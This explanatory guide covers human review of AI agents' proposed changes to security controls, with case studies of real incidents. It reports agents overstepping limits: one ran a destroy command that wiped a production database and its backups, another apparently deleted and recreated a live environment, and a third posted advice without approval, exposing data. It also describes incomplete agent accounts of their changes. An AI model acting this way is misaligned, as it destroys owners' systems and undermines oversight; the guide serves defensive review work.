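# How People Should Review AI-Proposed Changes to Security Controls Before They Run

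## What an agent's change plan is and where people can check it

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as running commands or editing files, to carry out a task. Software teams now give agents work that people used to do by hand, including changing code, reconfiguring servers and networks, and rewriting the rules on who can access what. Before it acts, an agent can produce a change plan, which states what it is about to change. A person can then approve the plan, send it back or refuse it.

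Plans that affect a security control deserve slow reading. A security control is anything that prevents, limits or records unwanted access or damage, or lets people recover from it. A login check prevents strangers from getting in. An access rule can limit a reporting program to reading only the sales table. An audit log records who did what. A backup lets a team recover after someone deletes the wrong thing. In a well-run organisation, each control has an owner, the person or team answerable for it.

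Security controls are hard to review because they have almost no visible effect when nothing is going wrong. If an agent deletes the login check, every legitimate user can still get in. If it turns off the audit log, the application runs as before, perhaps a little faster. Ordinary tests check that permitted actions work, so they still pass. Only a negative test, which checks that a forbidden action still fails, would catch the loss. An agent can therefore make a silent removal, which means deleting, disabling or weakening a control without mentioning it, and nothing will look broken. This can happen without any bad intent.

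### From request to plan to execution

Many coding agents have a plan mode, which separates deciding on a change from making it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes one in unusual detail for OpenDev, an open-source agent. When a person types a planning command, or words a request in a way that suggests planning, the main agent starts a second agent, the Planner, and gives it tools for reading files and searching code. The Planner has no tools for editing that code, so keeping it from making edits doesn't depend on a permission check. It explores the code, works out the risks and the order of the changes, and writes a plan with seven parts: goal, context, files to modify, new files to create, implementation steps, verification criteria and risks. The person reads the plan and either returns it with comments or approves it. After approval, the main agent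 starts work with its full set of tools.

Look at that list of seven parts as a security reviewer would. It has a place for files to modify and a place for new files, but no place for deletions and none for the controls that the change affects. A careful Planner might put a weakened control under "risks", but the format doesn't require it. Approval also unlocks far more than the plan describes: the main agent can now edit any file and run any command that its general settings allow, so departures from an approved plan remain possible. (OpenDev has other safeguards at this stage, including a blocklist of dangerous commands and optional approval of single actions.)

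Commercial tools follow the same pattern with some variations. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* allows read-only database queries during planning. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends planning for ambiguous or high-impact work and suggests skipping it for obvious bug fixes and renames. That advice is sensible for saving time, but it sorts tasks by how clear they are, and a clear one-line bug fix can remove a login check.

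According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the coding agent Claude Code has a plan mode that blocks edits until the person approves a plan. While planning, Claude Code may still run some commands if a classifier, a second model that judges actions, allows them. Many sessions never produce a plan for approval. On Pro, Max and Team subscriptions, terminal sessions normally start in "auto mode", in which the classifier reviews actions instead of the person. Enterprise accounts start in a manual mode that asks before most actions. Someone on a Team subscription who wants to see a plan first has to choose plan mode.

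### Prose plan, diff and permission prompt

Someone who says "I reviewed the change" may have read the agent's prose plan, a diff, or a permission prompt. Suppose a nightly report can't reach its database and someone asks an agent to fix that. The prose plan might be "Update the network rules so that the report job can connect." A diff, which is a line-by-line or field-by-field comparison of the state before and after, would show the permitted source address changing from one internal range to 0.0.0.0/0 (every address on the internet). A permission prompt, which is a request to approve one action, would show the command `terraform apply tfplan`. All three are accurate, but only the diff shows the problem, and only to a reader who knows what 0.0.0.0/0 means.

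The prose plan is the agent's own account, usually written before the work, so the agent chooses what to mention and predicts what it will do. The plan can leave out a change, or give its purpose ("so that the report job can connect") without saying how far it reaches. Mismatches between description and code occur in practice, and Gong and colleagues studied them in agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers submit for merging into a shared project. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that maintainers accept mismatched requests less often and take longer over them. Some mismatched requests are therefore still merged.

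A tool computes the diff, so its completeness doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. But the diff doesn't explain what the changes mean. A deleted permission check looks like any other deleted line, and it may be one of several hundred. A diff also covers only what the tool compared. If an agent adds a way into the application that bypasses the login check, the diff shows only the added code and doesn't include the code for the login check.

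A permission prompt shows the exact command but little of its context. If the command runs a script, the prompt may show the script's name but not its contents. A setting made ten steps earlier can determine whether the command affects a test system or the live one. A series of commands can also do damage that isn't apparent from any single command, and reviewers pay less attention as requests accumulate, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic documents that some shell command prompts in Claude Code include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a person approving one command can also hand the review of later ones to the classifier.

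### Terraform's plan, and the record behind it

The network rule in that example was stored in a text file. In this approach, called infrastructure as code, people describe servers, networks and permissions in text files, and a tool builds them from the description. An agent can edit a firewall this way as easily as a web page, and people can review the edit before it takes effect. They couldn't easily do that when an administrator made changes by clicking through a control panel.

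Terraform, a widely used tool of this kind made by HashiCorp, works in two steps. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes the plan step, in which Terraform reads the current condition of the resources it already manages, compares the text files with its record of those resources, and lists the actions that would make the real infrastructure match the files. The plan step changes no real resources. In the apply step, Terraform carries out the listed actions.

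The record is the state file, and every plan depends on it. A company's cloud account may hold a hundred databases, but Terraform manages only those listed in this file. If a database is listed but its description has been removed from the text files, Terraform proposes to destroy it, as training notes from KodeKloud explain. If a description is in the text files but the matching database isn't listed, Terraform proposes to create one, even if that database is already running. A plan computed from an incorrect state file is wrong even if Terraform's computation is correct, and the plan's list of additions and deletions may not reveal the error.

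HashiCorp's documentation describes other gaps. Someone may change the system between the plan and the apply step, so HashiCorp advises people to check the final plan even if they have reviewed an earlier one. Terraform masks sensitive values on screen and marks some others as known only after the apply step. The `-refresh=false` option stops Terraform from checking the real resources, which can leave the plan incomplete or wrong. The `-target` option restricts the plan to chosen resources and their dependencies, and HashiCorp reserves it for exceptional circumstances. An agent that runs Terraform can set these options itself, so a reviewer should check the command that produced the plan as well as the plan's contents.

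Terraform can save a plan to a file, and HashiCorp says that applying the file performs exactly the actions listed in it. A person who reviews the saved plan and lets the agent apply only that file has therefore approved a specific set of actions. Approving the agent's summary of a plan doesn't provide the same assurance about what will run.

### What NIST already asked for

The general problem is older than AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security and privacy controls, Special Publication 800-53, which US federal agencies must use and many companies borrow from. Three entries in its fifth revision (2020) describe most of what a reviewer of agents' plans is trying to do.

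CM-3, on configuration change control, requires an organisation to decide which kinds of change need formal control. For each proposed change of those kinds, the organisation must explicitly consider security and privacy in its review, approve or disapprove the proposal, document the decision, and keep records of the change. CM-4, on impact analysis, requires the organisation to analyse how a change would affect security and privacy before making it. Under an enhancement to CM-4, people verify after the change that the affected controls are in place, operate as intended and produce the desired result. AC-5, on separation of duties, requires the organisation to identify duties that different people should hold and set access rights to match, so that nobody can abuse their privileges without an accomplice.

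Plan mode provides the approval step in CM-3 but not the impact analysis in CM-4. Under "risks", the agent analyzes its own proposal, and under "verification criteria", it chooses the tests for its own work. Someone else has to assess how the change affects existing controls, then test those controls after the change is made.

AC-5 is harder to apply. When a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, whether a second party has reviewed the change depends on whether the developer counts as the agent's reviewer or as the change's author. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, which measured reviews on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person who examined them. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests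 was 21.5%. Whether agents' changes get independent review more or less often than human-written ones therefore depends on how that developer is classified. For security controls, it seems right to count the developer as the author, because the developer wanted the report job to connect and is the person least likely to object to how it was done.

Adding a second AI system as a reviewer isn't enough either. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, found that GitHub Copilot's own review bot wrote 91.0% of the automated reviews on pull requests from the Copilot agent. They worry that a reviewer and an author from the same provider may share blind spots. More recent guidance retains the older principles of least privilege, auditability and human oversight, which are among the ten principles for managing the risks of agents in the 2026 Singapore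 Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

### How many changes, and how many get a review

NIST's procedure assumes that people can keep up with the proposals. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, November 2026), a paper on teaching coding agents to stop repeating their security mistakes, uses two figures to show why that is doubtful. The share of GitHub pull requests that began as an agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September, and 58.2% of agents' pull requests in popular repositories (projects' stores of code) received no explicit review. Both figures are real, but they come from different years and should be considered separately.

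The volume figure comes from GitHub's annual report of October 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) gives the same numbers. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese account of the report, gives more detail. Agents drafted about 110 million pull requests in September, roughly six times the March number. About 87% of them changed more than one file, compared with 79% of pull requests with no detected agent. Developers merged 90% of the agents' pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the others. In February, the agents' merge rate had been slightly lower than the others'.

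The review figure is much older. It comes from Li and colleagues, whose data stop on 22 June 2025, only weeks after some of these agents launched. They found that 58.2% of 7,122 agent pull requests had no explicit review. That total includes pull requests that were never merged, so 58.2% is not the share that developers merged without review. In the same repositories, a larger share of human-written pull requests, 75.3%, had no explicit review.

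Later counts vary widely. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review on 61.38% of 33,596 agent pull requests. In repositories with both agent and human authors, that share fell to 28.92% for agents, compared with 34.52% for people. Based on their counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2% on human-written requests.

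Agarwal and colleagues give the best figure for changes that developers merged. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the roughly 14% for human-written ones by early 2026. This is good news, but they warn that equally defensible methods can reverse such trends, and they point to another study in which individual reviewers became more lenient over time. Their data also end before the surge of summer 2026. Small differences between agents and people mean little, because the rate for human-written changes alone ranges from 14% to 75% across these three studies, depending on what each one counted.

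Reviewers may have to catch the same type of mistake again after an agent has fixed it. Guo and colleagues tested three coding agents that ran on the same model. When shown the security tests their code had failed, the agents repaired 85.7% of the flaws. In a new session, they made the same type of mistake in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the failure.

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents, about 4% of its sample, and found that maintainers merged them less often and took longer over them than over other pull requests. The researchers found these requests by searching titles and descriptions for security terms, then checking the results by hand. Their evidence of extra scrutiny therefore applies to changes described as security work, not to those that remove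 a security control without mentioning it.

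## DataTalks.Club: an owner accepted the agent's explanation and lost the production database

On the night of 26 February 2026, the coding agent Claude Code deleted the database, network and servers behind DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. The club's founder, Alexey Grigorev, was directing the agent and saw it run the command. He had experience with Terraform, which he teaches in his own courses. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, his post from early March, gives the fullest account, and he added details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Both accounts rely on his memory and agree on the order of events, though they word the agent's messages differently.

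### From a missing file to a deleted platform

Grigorev wanted to move the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which already hosted his course platform. He decided to add the site to the platform's Terraform project so that both could share one private network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. From then on, a Terraform command meant for a small website could also affect the course platform. He should have asked at this point what else a command in the shared project could delete.

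At about 10 p.m. he let the agent run Terraform's plan and apply steps. He had recently changed laptops, and the state file, Terraform's record of the resources it manages, was still on the old one, although he thought he kept it in online storage. The plan listed about a hundred resources to create, when he had expected five or six. He was running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts, so Terraform was already creating them when he noticed. He asked why there were so many, and the agent answered that, according to the state file, nothing existed yet. He cancelled the apply step, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

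Up to this point he was reviewing well. He compared the plan with what he expected, asked about the difference and got a correct answer. But the answer also meant Terraform was working from the wrong record, and cancelling the apply step didn't fix that. Asking "Where is the right state file, and what should wait until we've sorted this out?" would have delayed any deletions.

Instead, Grigorev went on to the clean-up. He told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool, which acts on the cloud account directly and doesn't use Terraform's state file. In the interview he recalled also telling it to leave production alone, delete only the new resources, and show him the list first. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them. Neither account mentions that he saw a list. It would have been reasonable to ask which resources the agent had identified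 and how it knew they were new. A list of IDs and creation times would have let him check the agent's sorting and given him a record to compare later deletions with.

Meanwhile, Grigorev archived the Terraform folder on his old laptop, including the state file, and copied the archive to his new laptop. The agent was still deleting resources, but he thought it had finished and pointed it to the archive so that it could compare the old resources with the new. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the new one, and Grigorev didn't notice. He could have asked whether the deletions had finished and told the agent to unpack the archive somewhere else.

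The agent then wrote that it couldn't continue the job the same way and would run `terraform destroy` instead. It said that because Terraform had created the resources, removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler than through AWS CLI", the command-line tool. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. He would have saved the platform by asking what the state file listed at that moment.

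At around 11 p.m. the course site stopped loading. The owner opened the AWS control panel and found that the database, private network, application servers, load balancers (which spread traffic across servers) and guarded entry point for administrators were gone.

### Why the same command can be harmless or ruinous

HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* says `terraform destroy` removes every object that the Terraform configuration manages. The command doesn't name the databases or networks it will delete. Terraform identifies them from the state file, which links each label in the configuration files to the ID of one real object, as HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains. By default, Terraform keeps the state file in the folder where someone runs the command, so replacing it with a different state file changes what the command will delete.

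Suppose the text files give the private network the label `aws_vpc.main`. To delete that network, Terraform looks up the label's ID in the state file and sends AWS a request to delete the network with that ID. In the state file that Terraform wrote that evening, the label points to an hour-old duplicate network, and deleting it does no harm. In the state file from the old laptop, the label points to the network that the live course platform runs on. The same command and text files can therefore delete either network, with Terraform working correctly in both cases.

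The list at 10 p.m. was long for the same reason. Terraform creates whatever is missing from the state file. These rules give the following results for the three situations that evening.

| State file in the working folder | What it lists | What `terraform plan` proposes | What `terraform destroy` deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (10 p.m.) | Nothing | Create about a hundred resources | Nothing |
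| Written during the cancelled apply step | The duplicates made so far | Create the rest | Those duplicates |
| Copied from the old laptop | The live course platform | Create the few resources for the new site | The live course platform |

The file from the old laptop was the accurate one. That made it suitable for adding a website but not for a clean-up, because it let Terraform find and delete the whole platform. If it fully replaced the newer file, as Grigorev describes, Terraform had also lost its record of the duplicates, so the command could no longer do the job he had approved it for.

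Narrowing the command with `-target` wouldn't have been a reliable fix, because the option takes a label and the old state file mapped the duplicate network's label to the production network.

### What a list of deletions would have shown

A reviewer can run `terraform plan -destroy` to list everything a destroy command would remove, without deleting anything. Sample output published by the software vendor Firefly ends with the line `Plan: 0 to add, 0 to change, 35 to destroy`, followed by the web addresses of a database and a load balancer that would be destroyed.

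Grigorev's list would have been longer. Without a state file, Terraform had planned to create about a hundred resources, and only five or six of those belonged to the new site, so the old state file probably listed more than ninety. He expected only the leftovers from an apply step he had interrupted, which the agent had already been cleaning up. The total alone should have stopped him, as the hundred unexpected creations had an hour earlier.

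The destroy plan is better evidence than a list of resource labels because it includes IDs and addresses, which the reviewer can compare with those of the live system. HashiCorp's *terraform state list command* describes a quicker check, a single command that lists every resource in the current state file. But Terraform had built the duplicates from the same text files as production, so both sets carried the same labels, and a reviewer who saw `aws_vpc.main` in the list could easily have taken it for the duplicate.

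The agent's explanation was true but incomplete. Terraform had created the duplicates, and removing resources through Terraform is often tidier because the state file records which resources depend on which, and therefore the order in which to delete them. But Terraform had also created the production database, so the reason for deleting the duplicates applied equally to the course platform. The agent didn't mention that it had just replaced the state file, that the new method would delete everything in that file instead of a few chosen resources, or that the database's automatic backups would be deleted too. Grigorev judged whether the reason made sense, which it did, but he also needed to check whether the command would do what the reason described.

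A permission prompt might not have prevented the loss. It would have shown the words `terraform destroy`, but Grigorev had already seen the agent's proposal and agreed with it. Terraform also has its own safeguard, which normally lists the planned deletions and waits for someone to type "yes". In his timeline, Grigorev attributes the loss to an "auto-approve" command, which makes Terraform proceed without waiting.

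`terraform destroy` doesn't accept a saved plan file. If someone reviews a destroy plan and then lets the agent run that command, Terraform calculates a new plan, which may differ from the one they read. It's safer to save the destroy plan to a file and have the agent apply that file.

### The backups disappeared with the database

At first Grigorev wasn't worried, because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 a.m. The event log showed the latest backup, but when he clicked on it, nothing opened. This was because deleting a database also deletes its automated backups unless the request specifies otherwise, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*. Terraform has the same default. In GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, staff asked for a way to change that default in case Terraform deleted a database by accident.

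AWS does keep snapshots, which are copies of a database at one moment, if someone made them by hand. It also takes a final snapshot before deleting a database unless the request turns this off. Grigorev found neither kind, and he writes that the request told AWS to delete everything. His belief that the backups would survive was still reasonable. An AWS help page states that the service keeps a deleted database's automated backups for the period the customer has set, without mentioning the default that removes them.

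The deletion erased two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries from every course on the platform. One table held 1,943,200 rows. At about midnight Grigorev upgraded his AWS support contract, which added roughly 10% to his bill, and support staff replied within 40 minutes. They found a snapshot on their side that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He then rebuilt the database from it.

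He was lucky to get the data back, since AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says only that recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. He had already begun planning how to finish the current course without its records, and for older courses the loss would have been permanent. Another developer fared worse in July, when Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and backups saved only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026).

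### The safeguards he added and their limits

Grigorev started on new safeguards while he was waiting for AWS. The most valuable is probably a nightly copy of the data in S3, AWS's file storage. Terraform doesn't manage the copy, so another `terraform destroy` wouldn't delete it. The storage also keeps earlier versions of files, so an overwritten or deleted backup can be recovered. But the copies are in the same AWS account as the database, so anyone with broad enough access to that account, including an agent, could delete both.

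He also tests his backups now. Each night an automatic job builds a new database from the latest backup, counts the rows in one table, and stops the database, keeping it as a spare. This proves that the backup can be restored and queried, but not that every table is complete. A restored copy can also lack up to a day's work. The job deletes the previous night's copy, so it needs permission to delete databases.

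Deletion protection now exists in two places. AWS won't delete a database while the setting is on. AWS turns it on by default for databases created in its control panel, but Terraform doesn't create databases that way, so Grigorev had to turn it on himself. He admits that a command can turn it off. AWS says that doing so causes no outage, so the platform's users wouldn't notice.

The second protection is `prevent_destroy`, a line in the Terraform files that makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy the database. It would have stopped the command on 26 February. However, according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, the line works only while it remains in the files. If someone deletes the database's whole description, the line goes too, and Terraform will destroy the database at the next apply. When nurhun asked on HashiCorp's forum how to close this gap, in *Prevent_destroy with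 apply*, the answer was that only a policy outside Terraform could do it for certain. An agent blocked by either protection can remove it with a small edit or a single command, so a reviewer should treat a change to these settings as seriously as a deletion, even if the plan deletes nothing yet.

Grigorev also moved the state file to S3, so it no longer depends on one laptop. That fixes the fault that started the incident, but a destroy command run with the correct, shared state file would still delete everything listed in it. Agunbiade (2026), who works for Gruntwork, a company that sells Terraform tools, points out in *Thinking of using AI with Terraform?* that someone could also replace the state file in the middle of a job. HashiCorp strongly recommends keeping old versions of a state file stored in S3. This helps a team recover the file after a mistake, but it doesn't bring back a database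 that Terraform has deleted in the meantime.

Finally, Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform commands for him. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. This safeguard depends on his attention, and he told Rootly that he probably still has too much confidence in his Terraform skills. He said that a larger team should use separate AWS accounts for development and production, so that an agent working on one can't reach the other. He considers that too much work for a one-person business and accepts the risk.

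### He rejected good advice and accepted bad advice

By Grigorev's account, the agent proposed the destroy command and he let it run. Some readers blamed his instructions. Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder's production database, Indian-origin peer slams 'childish' prompt* quotes another founder, Varunram Ganesh, who joked that Grigorev had told Claude to destroy Terraform and was then upset when it did. Grigorev blames himself rather than Claude, but he also says that if he had been working by hand, he wouldn't have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run a destroy command, because he knows exactly what that does. He knew enough to prevent the loss, but he didn't know that the file had changed and didn't check.

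Earlier that evening, Grigorev had rejected Claude's suggestion to make AI Shipping Labs a separate Terraform project. The suggestion was right, so too much trust in the agent does not fully explain the loss. A separate project would have started with its own empty state file, and its first plan would have listed only the new site's resources. There would have been no duplicates of the course platform to clean up and no reason to fetch the old state file. Grigorev has since made the new site a separate project.

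He rejected that advice but accepted the destroy command, so a habit of either trusting or distrusting the agent would still have led him to one of the two mistakes. Both times he judged the proposal by how sensible it sounded. Sharing a network would save money, and one command would be simpler than many. He would have done better to ask what the next Terraform command could reach, which both times was the course platform.

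## Amazon and Meta: who was responsible for checking the change

Grigorev was working alone, so nobody else could have stopped the destroy command. At a large company, more people could stop such a command: the engineer using the agent, a colleague who reviews the change, the team that owns the affected control, and whoever sets the agent's permissions. After their own incidents, Amazon and Meta both pointed to the engineer, but the details suggest that others on that list share the responsibility.

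### Two accounts of the Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their cloud spending, broke down in one of Amazon's two cloud regions in mainland China. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that the outage lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also described an earlier outage, which three of them linked to Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent work without intervention in both cases, and called the outages small but foreseeable.

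In a statement on its website, Amazon blamed the outage on a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on while working in a cloud account. Amazon called the outage brief and said no customer had contacted it about it. It said the cause was user error, not AI, and argued that the same fault could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual work. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

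Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". This seems to conflict with its earlier comments to the Financial Times, which attributed "both instances" to user error and said the second hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. A fuller AWS statement in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* also says that new safeguards followed "these events". The simplest explanation is that a second incident happened, but customers didn't notice it and Amazon doesn't count it as an AWS outage.

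Both versions say that an AI tool was involved, which Amazon called a coincidence, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. They also agree that AWS afterwards trained staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Financial Times' sources add that Amazon's AI tools ran with the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers in both incidents didn't need a second person's approval, which would normally be required.

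Amazon says that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before any action. But that prompt goes to the engineer already using the agent, whereas a second approval would have come from someone else. It is unclear from either account whether the engineer saw a prompt and accepted the deletion, which would mean a person reviewed the change badly, or had set Kiro up to show no prompt, which would mean nobody reviewed it. The misconfigured role that Amazon cites explains how the deletion was possible, but not who, if anyone, judged it to be a good idea.

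### Amazon's retail outages and a disputed approval rule

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their features. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, and that the Financial Times saw both versions of the note.

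The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon published a correction saying that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance, but the correction gives no details. Roytburg cites CNBC's reporting on another document, in which senior vice-president Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop.

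The sign-off rule is therefore a poor example of what Amazon did. A better example is AWS's peer review for production access, which Amazon itself announced. Peer review also seems the better rule, because it depends on which system someone wants to reach, and that is fairly easy to establish. A rule for AI-assisted changes depends on how the engineer arrived at the change, which may leave no trace. In the wiki case, the AI only gave advice, so a reviewer looking for AI-written code would have found none.

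### Meta: an unapproved post and an unchecked change

Meta had a similar incident the same month. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report. An employee followed the advice. For almost two hours, Meta staff could open company and user data they weren't authorised to see, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

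By posting without approval, the agent removed one opportunity for review. It should have shown its answer only to the engineer who asked for it, so that they could test, correct or discard the advice. Blaming that engineer for a post they hadn't approved would be unfair. Whoever allowed the agent to write to the forum bears more responsibility, because the agent only needed permission to read the forum to analyse the question.

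The data was exposed when a second employee, who had the power to change the system, acted on the post's advice without checking it well enough, though headlines about a "rogue" agent draw attention to the posting. The same bad advice would have appeared on the forum even if the first engineer had read and approved it. If the second employee had checked it properly, the unapproved post would have been a minor nuisance.

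Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, made much the same point. Clayton said that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot. A footer labeled it as such, and the employee's own reply in the thread showed that they knew. Clayton added that the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing other checks. Expecting the engineer to know better is not much help. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the person who followed the advice was the one who had asked the question, and people usually ask because they don't know the answer.

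The mention of "other checks" is the useful half of the statement, because the employee could have asked the team that owned the data whether the change would alter who could see it before making it. Even if nobody had questioned the advice, a negative test afterwards with an account that shouldn't have access could have ended the exposure much sooner.

Clayton also said that "no user data was mishandled", which describes what people did with the access and doesn't contradict the report that they had it. Engadget cites a source who said there was no evidence that anyone had used the access or made the data public. That is reassuring about the harm, but the access control still failed, and it would have failed the same way if someone had been looking for data to steal.

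Clayton's other defence was that a human could have given the same bad advice. That's true, and a change to who can see user data deserves a check whoever suggested it. But people have had a long time to learn how colleagues go wrong. An essay excerpted by Harvard Kennedy School describes safeguards built around human mistakes, such as rotating casino dealers and marking the correct limb before surgery. A reader on a work forum can consider whether the colleague who replied works on the system and has been right before. An agent's answer offers fewer such clues, so it needs more checking than a trusted colleague's.

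### What the person may know and the agent may not

These incidents are a fair test of the common advice that professionals shouldn't outsource their judgement. The advice is more convincing about facts that an organisation rarely writes down where an agent can read them than as a general claim that people know more than agents. That claim is weak, because Claude was right to tell Grigorev to keep his two projects apart, and he overruled it.

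One such fact is who should have access. An agent can work out from the access rules who can open a table of user data, but whether those people should be able to depends on contracts, the law, promises to users and why someone restricted the table. If a restriction gets in the way of a task, the agent may not be able to tell from the rules alone whether the restriction is a mistake or was meant to block that task.

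The reviewer also has to consider how much disruption the business can bear. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a good way to repair a test system, and may be the quickest. Doing the same to Cost Explorer could stop customers from seeing their bills for half a day. An outage that long would cost far more at the checkout on Amazon's shopping site. An agent can estimate how long a rebuild will take, but someone with authority over the service has to decide whether that is acceptable.

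People may also know that a document is out of date or that a system doesn't work as documented. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) includes an example from David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. An AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's system. Loker said the code might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the production database.

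A company can close this gap in knowledge by writing down its access policies and the outages it can tolerate, and giving them to the agent. People also lack information at times. The Amazon engineer who followed the wiki-based advice apparently didn't realise that the page was outdated. As agents get better at finding and using such information, the case for human review will have to depend less on what people know and more on who is responsible for the result.

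### Who answers for the result

In an interview quoted by Hembree (2026) in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said that if his agent writes a script, runs it and causes an outage, "that's still my responsibility". Amazon gives each agent its own identity, so its logs record that an agent acted on Brandwine's behalf. Investigators can then distinguish the agent's actions from the person's and still know whom to ask.

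Brandwine also observes that agents, unlike people, don't fear losing their jobs or going to prison. This is a practical reason to keep a person answerable. If a company can discipline an engineer for approving dangerous changes, other engineers have a reason to check more carefully. The company can restrict or replace an agent, but that possibility doesn't make the agent more careful when it drafts a plan.

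Other pressures at work can conflict with this one. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) tells Amazon's engineers that the company should judge them by long-term outcomes. Terkowitz admits that Amazon has sometimes measured AI usage and counted code changes and reviews instead, and calls these measures deeply flawed. Rosner-Uddin reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. An engineer whose manager counts reviews benefits from approving quickly and faces consequences only if something breaks.

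### How automation bias works

Even a conscientious reviewer can make mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. Much of the research comes from aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task. Some had a highly reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. People without the computer did better at monitoring.

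Those who had the computer made two kinds of error. They missed problems because the computer hadn't pointed them out (errors of omission), and they followed its recommendations even when their training and the accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it (errors of commission).

Someone reviewing an agent's plan can make either kind of error. The Meta employee's mistake looks like an error of commission, because the employee acted on bad advice. A silent removal can lead to an error of omission. If the plan never mentions the audit log, the reviewer has no prompt to check it, and the gap is easier to miss when the rest of the plan is careful.

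Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research and found automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that training and instructions couldn't prevent it. A warning label therefore offers limited protection, and the footer on the Meta agent's post didn't prevent the breach. Distrust doesn't guarantee checking either. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% didn't trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. (SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a tool for scanning code.)

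Automation bias differs from approval fatigue, though the two can occur together. In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), Brandwine describes fatigue. He compares reviewers to new hospital staff who run to every alarm, find the patient well each time, and gradually stop responding. He says people who review agents' actions also start well but soon do a poor job. Fatigue comes from repeated requests, so sending fewer can reduce it. Automation bias can affect a reviewer who gets only one request that day, and nothing in the reports suggests that too many requests had worn down the Meta employee.

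Making people accountable seems to help. In a further experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors of both kinds. The tasks were simulated flights, so the size of the effect may not carry over to software. The result still supports naming a specific person who must explain the decision, rather than asking a team to "keep an eye on" an agent.

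### What a second reviewer adds

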